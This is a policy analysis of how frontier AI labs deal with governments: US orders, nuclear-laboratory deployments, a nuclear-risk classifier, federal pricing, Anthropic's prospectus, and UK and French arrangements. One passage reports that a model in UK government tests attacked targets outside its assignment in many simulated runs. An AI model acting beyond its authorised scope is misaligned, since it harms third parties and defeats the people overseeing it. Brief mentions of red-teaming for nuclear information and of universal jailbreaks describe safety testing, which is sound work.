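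This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos, since both labs sell a limited product widely and give the stronger one to vetted users. But OpenAI announced its limits before the release, so customers did not lose anything they were already using. On 6 October, Anthropic extended this approach by creating three levels of access for security professionals and placing Glasswing members in one of them.

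Vetting users does not remove every danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. An agency with full access would need to limit what the model can reach as well as who can use it.

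### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

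Executive Order 14409 deals with individual models before release, while the accord covers how a company manages its risks, including after release, and relies on private auditors for much of the checking. A good auditor could find weaknesses that a 30-day government test would miss. But a company that pays its auditor has some influence over it, and without a legal duty the company could ignore a bad report.

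The government still has considerable power over the signatories. Most of them sell models or chips to it, and the June order showed that it could take a lab's newest product off the market within hours. Anthropic signed four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the lab as a supply-chain risk, so it is under that designation while also being the president's partner in AI safety.

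Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. If the force also oversees the accord, Clayton will supervise the labs' promises while being responsible for intelligence agencies that want to use the labs' best models.

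## Frontier models in the nuclear laboratories

A frontier lab can test its model's hacking ability on a practice network, but it cannot run an equivalent test for nuclear weapons because the facts that distinguish a dangerous answer from a harmless one are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has those facts but does not build frontier models.

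Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts worked in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in one before.

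The NNSA's three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are also customers for the models.

### Claude at Livermore

On 9 July 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Livermore would offer Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to the whole laboratory. The expansion followed a pilot and a March event for thousands of the laboratory's scientists, according to FedScoop. Anthropic put the number of staff at "about 10,000" in the announcement and "over 10,000" less than a week later in its post about the Pentagon award. Both figures count the people who could use Claude, and the number who did may be much smaller.

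Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) says Claude is meant to work through large datasets and suggest hypotheses in fields that include nuclear deterrence, materials science and climate. Claude for Enterprise is a commercial online service, so staff presumably keep warhead designs out of it. Much of the physics and materials science behind deterrence is unclassified, and Claude could help with that. Because Anthropic runs the service, it could cut off the laboratory's access.

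### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories dates from 30 January 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three NNSA laboratories. These models reason through a problem in steps before answering. The figure of about 15,000 scientists in OpenAI's post covers all the national laboratories, not just the researchers with access to Venado.

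By 28 August 2025, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and to develop safeguards against biological threats. Plutonium in a warhead changes as it decays, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so scientists have to predict from experiments and simulations whether old warheads would still work. A reasoning model might help them write simulation code or interpret measurements, but the announcement does not describe o3's part in the work.

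It also reports no results obtained with o3. NNSA (2025) credits Venado with breakthroughs in materials, disease treatment and power grid reliability, but these came from the machine's first year, before it moved to the classified network. Both announcements say that the national laboratories use OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but neither says how well any of them work. Secrecy could explain the lack of results from Venado, but not the lack of results from unclassified research.

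In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. The Los Alamos deployment is hard to reconcile with that statement, because o3 had already been running on a classified government computer for six months. OpenAI may have meant only the Pentagon's networks.

The arrangement also differs from OpenAI's Pentagon contract, under which the company hosts its models in the cloud. The government owns Venado, so o3 would probably keep running there if OpenAI ended the partnership, but the laboratories would lose access to newer models and help from OpenAI's engineers.

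### A classifier for nuclear questions

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. A student and a weapons designer may ask similar questions about enrichment or reactor physics, and someone without access to classified research cannot always tell which details matter. A classifier built only from public sources might have flagged harmless conversations and missed the ones that worry weapons experts.

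The two sides also had to keep information from each other. The NNSA could not hand over its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the agency its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they managed:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that work, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
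3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled each prompt correctly. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the process.

A list like this can describe a suspicious question without containing the answer, just as a customs officer can learn which machine parts to look for without learning how to build the machine.

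In the test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged no harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

These figures also imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, so the missed prompts made up 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73.

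Eighty harmless conversations are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of such conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic was therefore too confident in concluding that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". The company also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and does not say whether the final scores come from prompts that were not used in earlier rounds. If they don't, the classifier may do worse on new prompts than it did in the final tests.

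Small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are so rare. Suppose the classifier screens a million conversations and 100 of them are truly dangerous. At the detection rate in the test, it would catch about 95 and miss five. The number of false alarms would depend on the error rate:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Share of all flags that are truly dangerous |
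|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | about 100 | 49 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 3.6 per cent | about 36,000 | 0.3 per cent |

Even with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, reviewers would find more than ten harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The real error rate across all of Claude's traffic may be lower, since the classifier is unlikely to mistake a recipe for a weapons question. Harmless conversations about nuclear subjects are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

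Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic does not give detection or false-alarm rates for real use.

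Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project security theatre. She argued that if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, the model has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless. She is right that a model without such secrets cannot reveal them, but it might still help someone collect scattered public facts, understand them and do the calculations. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude and then decided the classifier was worth building, which suggests that it saw some danger. Its findings are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how large the danger was.

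### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to combine AI with the government's supercomputers and scientific data. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Livermore, notes that Trump's order compares the programme's urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Seven of the Genesis Mission's 26 research challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

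On 18 December the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda usually record what the signatories hope to do and are not binding. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the organisations as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the department, though FedScoop reported that others, such as the start-up Radical AI, had none.

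In its post, Anthropic calls its arrangement with the Energy Department a "multi-year partnership" but describes its plans tentatively. It "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents for the department and connect Claude to scientific instruments. It also "aspires to expand" its existing work through "potential future arrangements". *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech*, a press report, states more firmly that Anthropic "will supply" the models and engineers. It also says that OpenAI's memorandum covers putting frontier models into the laboratories' research environments.

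The AI labs have their own reasons to take part. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on fifty years of the Department of Energy's research, and it plans to use what it learns from the work to improve its tools. A competitor could not buy that research elsewhere or recreate it.

The department set up a consortium in February 2026 to turn these intentions into projects, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). By July it had 41 members from industry and the non-profit sector, alongside the national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. The Department of Energy (2026) then announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. It did not name the companies, say how much each had committed or explain how it had valued the credits. Computing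 credits cost a supplier less than their list price, so the companies may be giving up much less than $800 million.

| Arrangement | What the lab provides | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Claude for about 10,000 staff | Anthropic and Livermore expanded it after a pilot |
| Los Alamos | An OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer | Signed in January 2025 and running by August |
| Nuclear classifier | Screening of some Claude conversations | Running by August 2025 |
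| Genesis memoranda | Models, tools and engineers | Signed statements of intent |
| Genesis consortium | Part of the $800 million in credits, services and funding | The department calls it committed but does not name the contributors |

Early Genesis work may not depend much on the frontier labs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Aires Tide, a project covering design, manufacturing and flight testing, as an early example of the programme in practice, and lists only government sites as collaborators. The department also requires anything made for Genesis to be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means it must not tie the laboratories to one company's technology.

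### After the February directive

Trump's order of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products applied to the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon. Claude was then available at both Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). On 2 March, *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using it without endangering their government work. Four days later, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

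The department apparently did more than conduct a review. In August Judge Lin found that it had imposed an unlawful sanction on Anthropic, but she rejected the same claim against agencies whose actions were not final. The department has not said publicly what it did about Claude at Livermore.

Her March injunction removed the legal basis for the ban, and staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got Claude back with their old conversations intact, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. No similar public report exists about Livermore. The Pentagon's surviving designation could affect only Livermore's work for the Pentagon.

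It is also unclear whether the NNSA still helps Anthropic with the classifier. The order could not have shut the classifier down, because Anthropic runs it on its own service and already had the list. The Energy Department had less reason to stop its other AI work. The order did not affect OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, and Genesis kept growing, although the July announcement does not show whether Anthropic contributed.

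The laboratories were probably less dependent on Claude than the Pentagon was. Without it, scientists would have had to switch to another model and might have lost time, but OpenAI's models were already in regular use across the national laboratories. Losing a research tool also does less immediate harm than losing software during a military operation. Livermore could still have suffered delays that it did not report, especially in weapons research.

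Anthropic depends on the government for the classifier more than the government depends on Anthropic. Livermore can get a general-purpose model from several companies, but Anthropic cannot hire another firm to tell it which nuclear questions worry warhead designers. If the NNSA stopped helping, Anthropic could keep using the current classifier but could not check it against new secret knowledge.

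The NNSA could take its expertise to another lab, and Anthropic has made that easier by offering its method to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the agency still needs each lab's cooperation, because the labs run the services where people ask questions and adopting the classifier is voluntary.

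## Civilian agency deals and what government business is worth to the labs

Most civilian agencies want help with letters, reports and software, and they buy much the same products as private companies. They do not need a nuclear classifier or a copy of a model on a secret network. The labs first sold them these products for almost nothing, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to charge for usage. Those prices and the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing are the best public evidence of what a lab would lose if the US government stopped buying from it.

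### The $1 offers

The General Services Administration's (GSA) OneGov programme negotiates a single price for the whole federal government. Its August 2025 agreement with Anthropic gave all three branches access to Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), though *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user. Google charged less, at 47 cents per agency for Gemini, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). OpenAI charged a flat fee until September 2026, when it moved to pricing by usage, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026).

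A department with 10,000 users would have paid $10,000 for Claude and 47 cents for Gemini. Neither sum would cover the computing for that many regular users, so the labs were almost certainly selling at a loss.

The labs most likely set their prices so low because they expected to charge more once agencies were locked in. A lab also gets its product through an agency's security and purchasing checks, and can cite the agency as a customer when it sells to banks or hospitals. Officials who use a lab's model every day may also be more sympathetic to the company when they write rules for it. And once one lab had offered its model for $1, a rival charging the usual price would have struggled to sell anything.

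Anthropic charged civilian agencies only $1 per user, so it lost very little civilian revenue between President Trump's order of February 2026 and the March injunction. But it stood to lose the sales it hoped to make after the $1 offer ended.

### The agreement of October 2026

On 27 October, four days before the $1 offer expired, the GSA and Anthropic agreed to a 40 per cent discount on usage. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that the discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software send requests to Claude. State, local, tribal and territorial governments can also use the discount. Customers pay for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, with no minimum commitment.

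For an agency that had been paying $1 per user, the "discount" raises the price and makes spending harder to predict. The research firm Gartner has warned that suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, according to The Vanguard USA. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

Because the deal sets no minimum purchase, an agency can stop buying whenever it likes, and Anthropic has no guaranteed income from it. If an agency is locked in, the cause will be the work its staff have built around Claude, not the contract.

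Under OpenAI's agreement, agencies know they can get a 50 per cent discount from the start of October 2026 until the end of 2028. The discount does not necessarily make ChatGPT cheaper than Claude, because the two companies' list prices differ and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

Anthropic estimates that its agreement will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40 per cent of the list price, the full list price is $2.5 billion, and governments would pay $1.5 billion. Anthropic doesn't give a period for the estimate, and the GSA did not specify when the agreement expires, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The payments would be $1.5 billion a year if the estimate covers one year, or about $670 million a year if it covers 27 months, the length of OpenAI's deal.

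The estimate also assumes that agencies would have bought just as much at full price, but some would have used Claude less or chosen a rival. The GSA says OneGov as a whole has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it on AI. If the GSA also calculated that total from list prices, it has the same weakness.

### How far civilian use has spread

Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. It also says that weekly active users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, and that usage across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the company's own figures, and Business Today (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified them.

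Anthropic's figures are hard to interpret even if they are accurate. An organisation could be a federal department with thousands of users or a town office with three, and the country has tens of thousands of local governments. Anthropic gives growth rates without the starting number of users, and a product with few users can grow eightfold quickly. February is also an awkward baseline because Trump's order came at the end of that month. Most importantly, the growth happened while federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user. How much of the growth lasts will become clear only after agencies have paid by the token for some months.

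Evidence that the model saves officials time is similarly thin. In a four-week pilot, 34 software developers in ten Utah state agencies tried Claude, and 71 per cent reported saving at least 20 hours. That would be about 24 people saving at least an eighth of their working time, but these are their own estimates. Anthropic also reports that a state team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days.

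The Department of Health and Human Services gave a better sign of demand in October, when it announced that it intended to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, meaning one without competing bids. Trump's order eight months earlier to stop using Anthropic's products had cost the department its access to Claude, which it later regained. The department may consider Claude the only suitable product for some of its work, or it may want to avoid moving work that already depends on Claude. In either case, it has accepted some dependence on Anthropic.

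### Government's share of revenue

Anthropic put revenue from government agency contracts at less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue in a draft of its prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Reuters saw the draft before the prospectus became public. According to figures thezvi collected, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, so the 1 per cent limit would be $46 million or $350 million, depending on the period.

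| Government business | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon award | $200 million in total | 1.4 per cent of the $14 billion run rate in February 2026; 0.4 per cent of the $47 billion run rate in May |
| Documented Pentagon commitment under that award | about $2 million | 0.01 per cent of the February run rate |
| State Department award, 2026 | $18,960 | Too small to register |
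| All government agency contracts, per the draft prospectus | Not stated | Under 1 per cent of annual revenue |
| October GSA agreement, if it lasts one year | $1.5 billion a year, implied | 2.2 per cent of third-quarter revenue at an annual rate |
| The same agreement, if it lasts 27 months | About $670 million a year, implied | 1 per cent of third-quarter revenue at an annual rate |

The Congressional Research Service found only one government contract with Anthropic on the federal spending website, the State Department award. The website doesn't list sales through intermediaries such as Palantir, and the draft prospectus may also leave out some of these sales if Anthropic counts them as private business.

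Even over 27 months, the GSA agreement would bring in nearly twice the higher limit of $350 million a year. Either Anthropic expects its government sales to grow several times over, or its $1 billion estimate covers a longer period. The agreement also includes state and local customers, who could contribute much of the growth.

OpenAI is still private and has not had to disclose how much of its revenue comes from government. Reuters' sources said in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award would be 0.4 per cent of that revenue, the same share as Anthropic's in May.

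SpaceX, which owns xAI, may have more to lose from a break with the government than a company that sells only AI, because a quarrel over Grok could endanger its rocket contracts. Before its listing in June, SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A US company must file a prospectus describing its finances and business risks before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

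Several of those risks come from the government. Anthropic warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. In the draft, it said that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the supply-chain-risk designation. It also warned that the government could take more measures like the June export order.

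Customers that sell to the government themselves are the most likely to hesitate. In May the design software company Figma told its investors that the designation might harm its government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Figma had used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. If it had to replace Claude in those products, it might find it simpler to use the replacement for all its customers, and Anthropic would lose private business as well. The danger to companies like Figma has since shrunk because the surviving designation covers only Pentagon work.

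Anthropic also warns of political retaliation for its public positions on AI safety and regulation. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, quotes its warning that government bodies might "disproportionately or selectively" target it. Its examples include investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff. Newsbeast, a Greek news site citing Politico, also lists unfavourable treatment in government purchasing.

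Companies list even unlikely dangers as risk factors because investors can sue if they leave out a serious one. But Anthropic had reason to list this danger, since a federal court had found in August that the government had already retaliated against it. The Federal Trade Commission's current investigation is much weaker evidence of retaliation, because it covers the whole industry.

### The claim of billions in lost business

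Anthropic said in its lawsuit that the government's "unprecedented campaign of retaliation" could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. The company had a reason to emphasise the worst case, because it needed to show serious harm to persuade judges to act quickly.

Anthropic's sales rose steeply after the Pentagon designated the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent on the previous quarter, and nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion. That works out to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so sales more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, even though that quarter also included the June export order.

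Growth slowed in the third quarter, though not obviously because of the designation. thezvi blames unpopular Claude models, a strong new OpenAI model and problems with how Anthropic retains customers' data, and also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

This growth shows that the government did not cripple Anthropic, but the company could still have lost revenue. A loss of $1 billion would be about 3 per cent of nine months' revenue and invisible in a business growing this fast. To measure any loss, Anthropic would have to identify the customers who left or never signed because of the dispute and estimate what they would have spent. The dispute also brought in some new users, who would partly offset any loss.

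The courts may also have prevented much of the harm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and all three are military contractors, so Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic applied to them. By the time of the draft prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon, $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If Judge Lin had not blocked the ban and those companies had obeyed it literally, Anthropic could have lost that computing power as well as its customers, which would have made billions of dollars a low estimate of the harm.

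Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the designation still stood. The company priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The share sale and a private placement together raised about $107 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

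Prospective buyers had talked of up to $2 trillion in early October. The federal appeals court's ruling is unlikely to explain the fall, because the court had already upheld the designation on 25 September. The Paypers links the lower estimates to a company briefing on its finances and to a drop in technology shares. Investors might still have paid more for Anthropic if it had been on good terms with the Pentagon, but there is no way to observe what they would have paid.

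Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to press it to settle an expensive dispute, as shareholders in listed companies often do. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits.

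### What the labs need besides revenue

Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the $200 million Pentagon ceiling equaled little more than one day's sales. The government can affect Anthropic's revenue far more by stopping its sales than by buying from it. If the June order had shut down every Anthropic model for its full 18 days, the company would have lost about $3.3 billion at the third-quarter rate. The actual loss was surely much smaller, because the order covered only two new models. Even so, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) after the order that there was definitely regulatory risk.

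An interruption would be especially dangerous because the company's largest bills are fixed. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a pause of a few weeks, but it might not survive a long ban on its best models.

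| What a lab needs | What the record documents | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Export permission | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 and later lifted the controls | Whether export law covers remote use of a model |
| Visas | The government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 | Whether the government would target them; the prospectus describes only a possibility |
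| Power and land | Anthropic warns that organised opposition to data centres may limit its computing | How much a lab depends on federal help, since local authorities and utilities make many of the decisions |
| Security help | Government experts helped build the nuclear classifier and tested models for dangerous abilities | How far intelligence agencies protect labs from spies, which they would normally keep secret |
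| Public finance or shareholding | Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the prospectus's political risks | Whether any US lab needs public money or would accept the state as an owner |

The visa figure is an imperfect measure of Anthropic's reliance on foreign staff, because it leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas but includes people who may have left. The company had about 5,300 employees in September. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions. Anthropic could easily pay it for all 219, at a cost of about $23 million, but paying would not help if the government refused to admit a particular researcher.

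Power and land may matter more over time. Anthropic told investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a major data centre, according to Newsbeast. A government could help a lab by speeding up permits or offering public land, or punish it by delaying permits. A delay would be harder to challenge than a supply-chain-risk designation, because there would be no public finding to contest and the lab would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

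The labs' need for government funding is less obvious. Anthropic raised its $107 billion from stock market investors and companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. But labs could need government money if investors lost confidence in AI while computing bills were still coming due. A government that rescued a lab could ask for shares or a say in its decisions in return.

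## Governments outside the United States

Foreign governments can buy many of the same models as US agencies, but they can't stop Washington from ordering an American lab to cut them off. Britain relies mostly on American labs and tries to stay useful to them by testing their models. France has chosen a domestic lab, Mistral AI, to supply its armed forces.

### Britain's memoranda

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the memoranda requires either side to buy or supply anything.

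DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers online public services and research into security risks. It is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves later purchasing decisions open. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has the same status and describes most of its projects as ones the partnership "may include".

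DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and offers the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models. Britain could not sue if Google withdrew that access. Google LLC of California signed the memorandum, so the US government still has authority over the models even though DeepMind has researchers in London.

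OpenAI's memorandum mentioned possible work in AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get easier approval and access to power. The company later pulled out of one of the first big projects there, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and moved its work to other departments.

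The known deployments are modest. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot a Claude-based assistant on the government's main website, initially for people looking for work. Anthropic's engineers work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own, though the system would still need Claude or another model to produce the answers. Officials also use OpenAI's GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. If either lab withdrew, the government could switch models or go back to doing the work by hand.

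In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, Kirkwood (2025) found it ironic that Britain planned to build "sovereign AI" with an American company, and expected OpenAI to favour start-ups that use its technology. Other governments have nevertheless followed Britain's example, including Australia, which published its own memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

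### Testing before release

AISI tests models, often before their public release, for dangerous abilities and ways around their safeguards. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*.

The labs benefit from having skilled testers attack their models and report weaknesses in time for them to be fixed. In one comparison, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Labs can also cite the tests in their own defence, as Anthropic did in June when it named AISI among the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

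Testing frontier models gives Britain early warning of what they can do, which is useful even to a country that never buys them. After AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, ministers told business leaders that it was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model the institute had assessed before. Their letter, the UK government's *AI cyber threats*, added that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

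Britain does not get the power to stop a release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one member said that AISI had found ways around the new models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address the alleged findings, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She also declined to promise AISI a legal power to delay launches.

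In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that a senior US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which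 could fit this policy if US reviewers had finished with those models first.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, described the renewed access as a reversal of US policy. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain regained access by lobbying and has no legal right to keep it.

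### France and Mistral

The French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, according to the ministry. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December (Army Recognition, *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*). It lets the whole ministry use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers affiliated bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission (Marchandon, 2026, *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

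France's defence ministry has not disclosed the value of its agreement with Mistral, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, so Mistral's military income cannot be compared with the American labs' awards.

Mistral says its models will run on French infrastructure and that it will customise them with the armed forces' data, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). Public accounts do not establish whether the ministry may retrain the models without Mistral or keep the customised versions when the agreement ends. Those rights would let the ministry go on improving its models alone in a dispute. Otherwise, it would be in much the same position as the Pentagon with Claude Gov.

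Reported uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work with Pendragon, a military robot unit (Thierry, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, 2026). Mistral and AMIAD also research robotics and embedded systems together, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

It is unclear how much capability France gives up by choosing Mistral. The ministry says Mistral's research team is among the best in the world, but it is Mistral's customer and gives this as a reason for its choice. No public results compare Mistral's current models with the leading American ones on French military tasks. Britain's science advisers want the country to keep access to the most advanced systems even if it builds its own, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*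 (2026). They evidently expect a gap between domestic and leading models.

The gap would matter more for some tasks than others. A slightly weaker model may be adequate for translation or summarising reports, but in cyber defence it might miss a flaw that an attacker with a better model finds.

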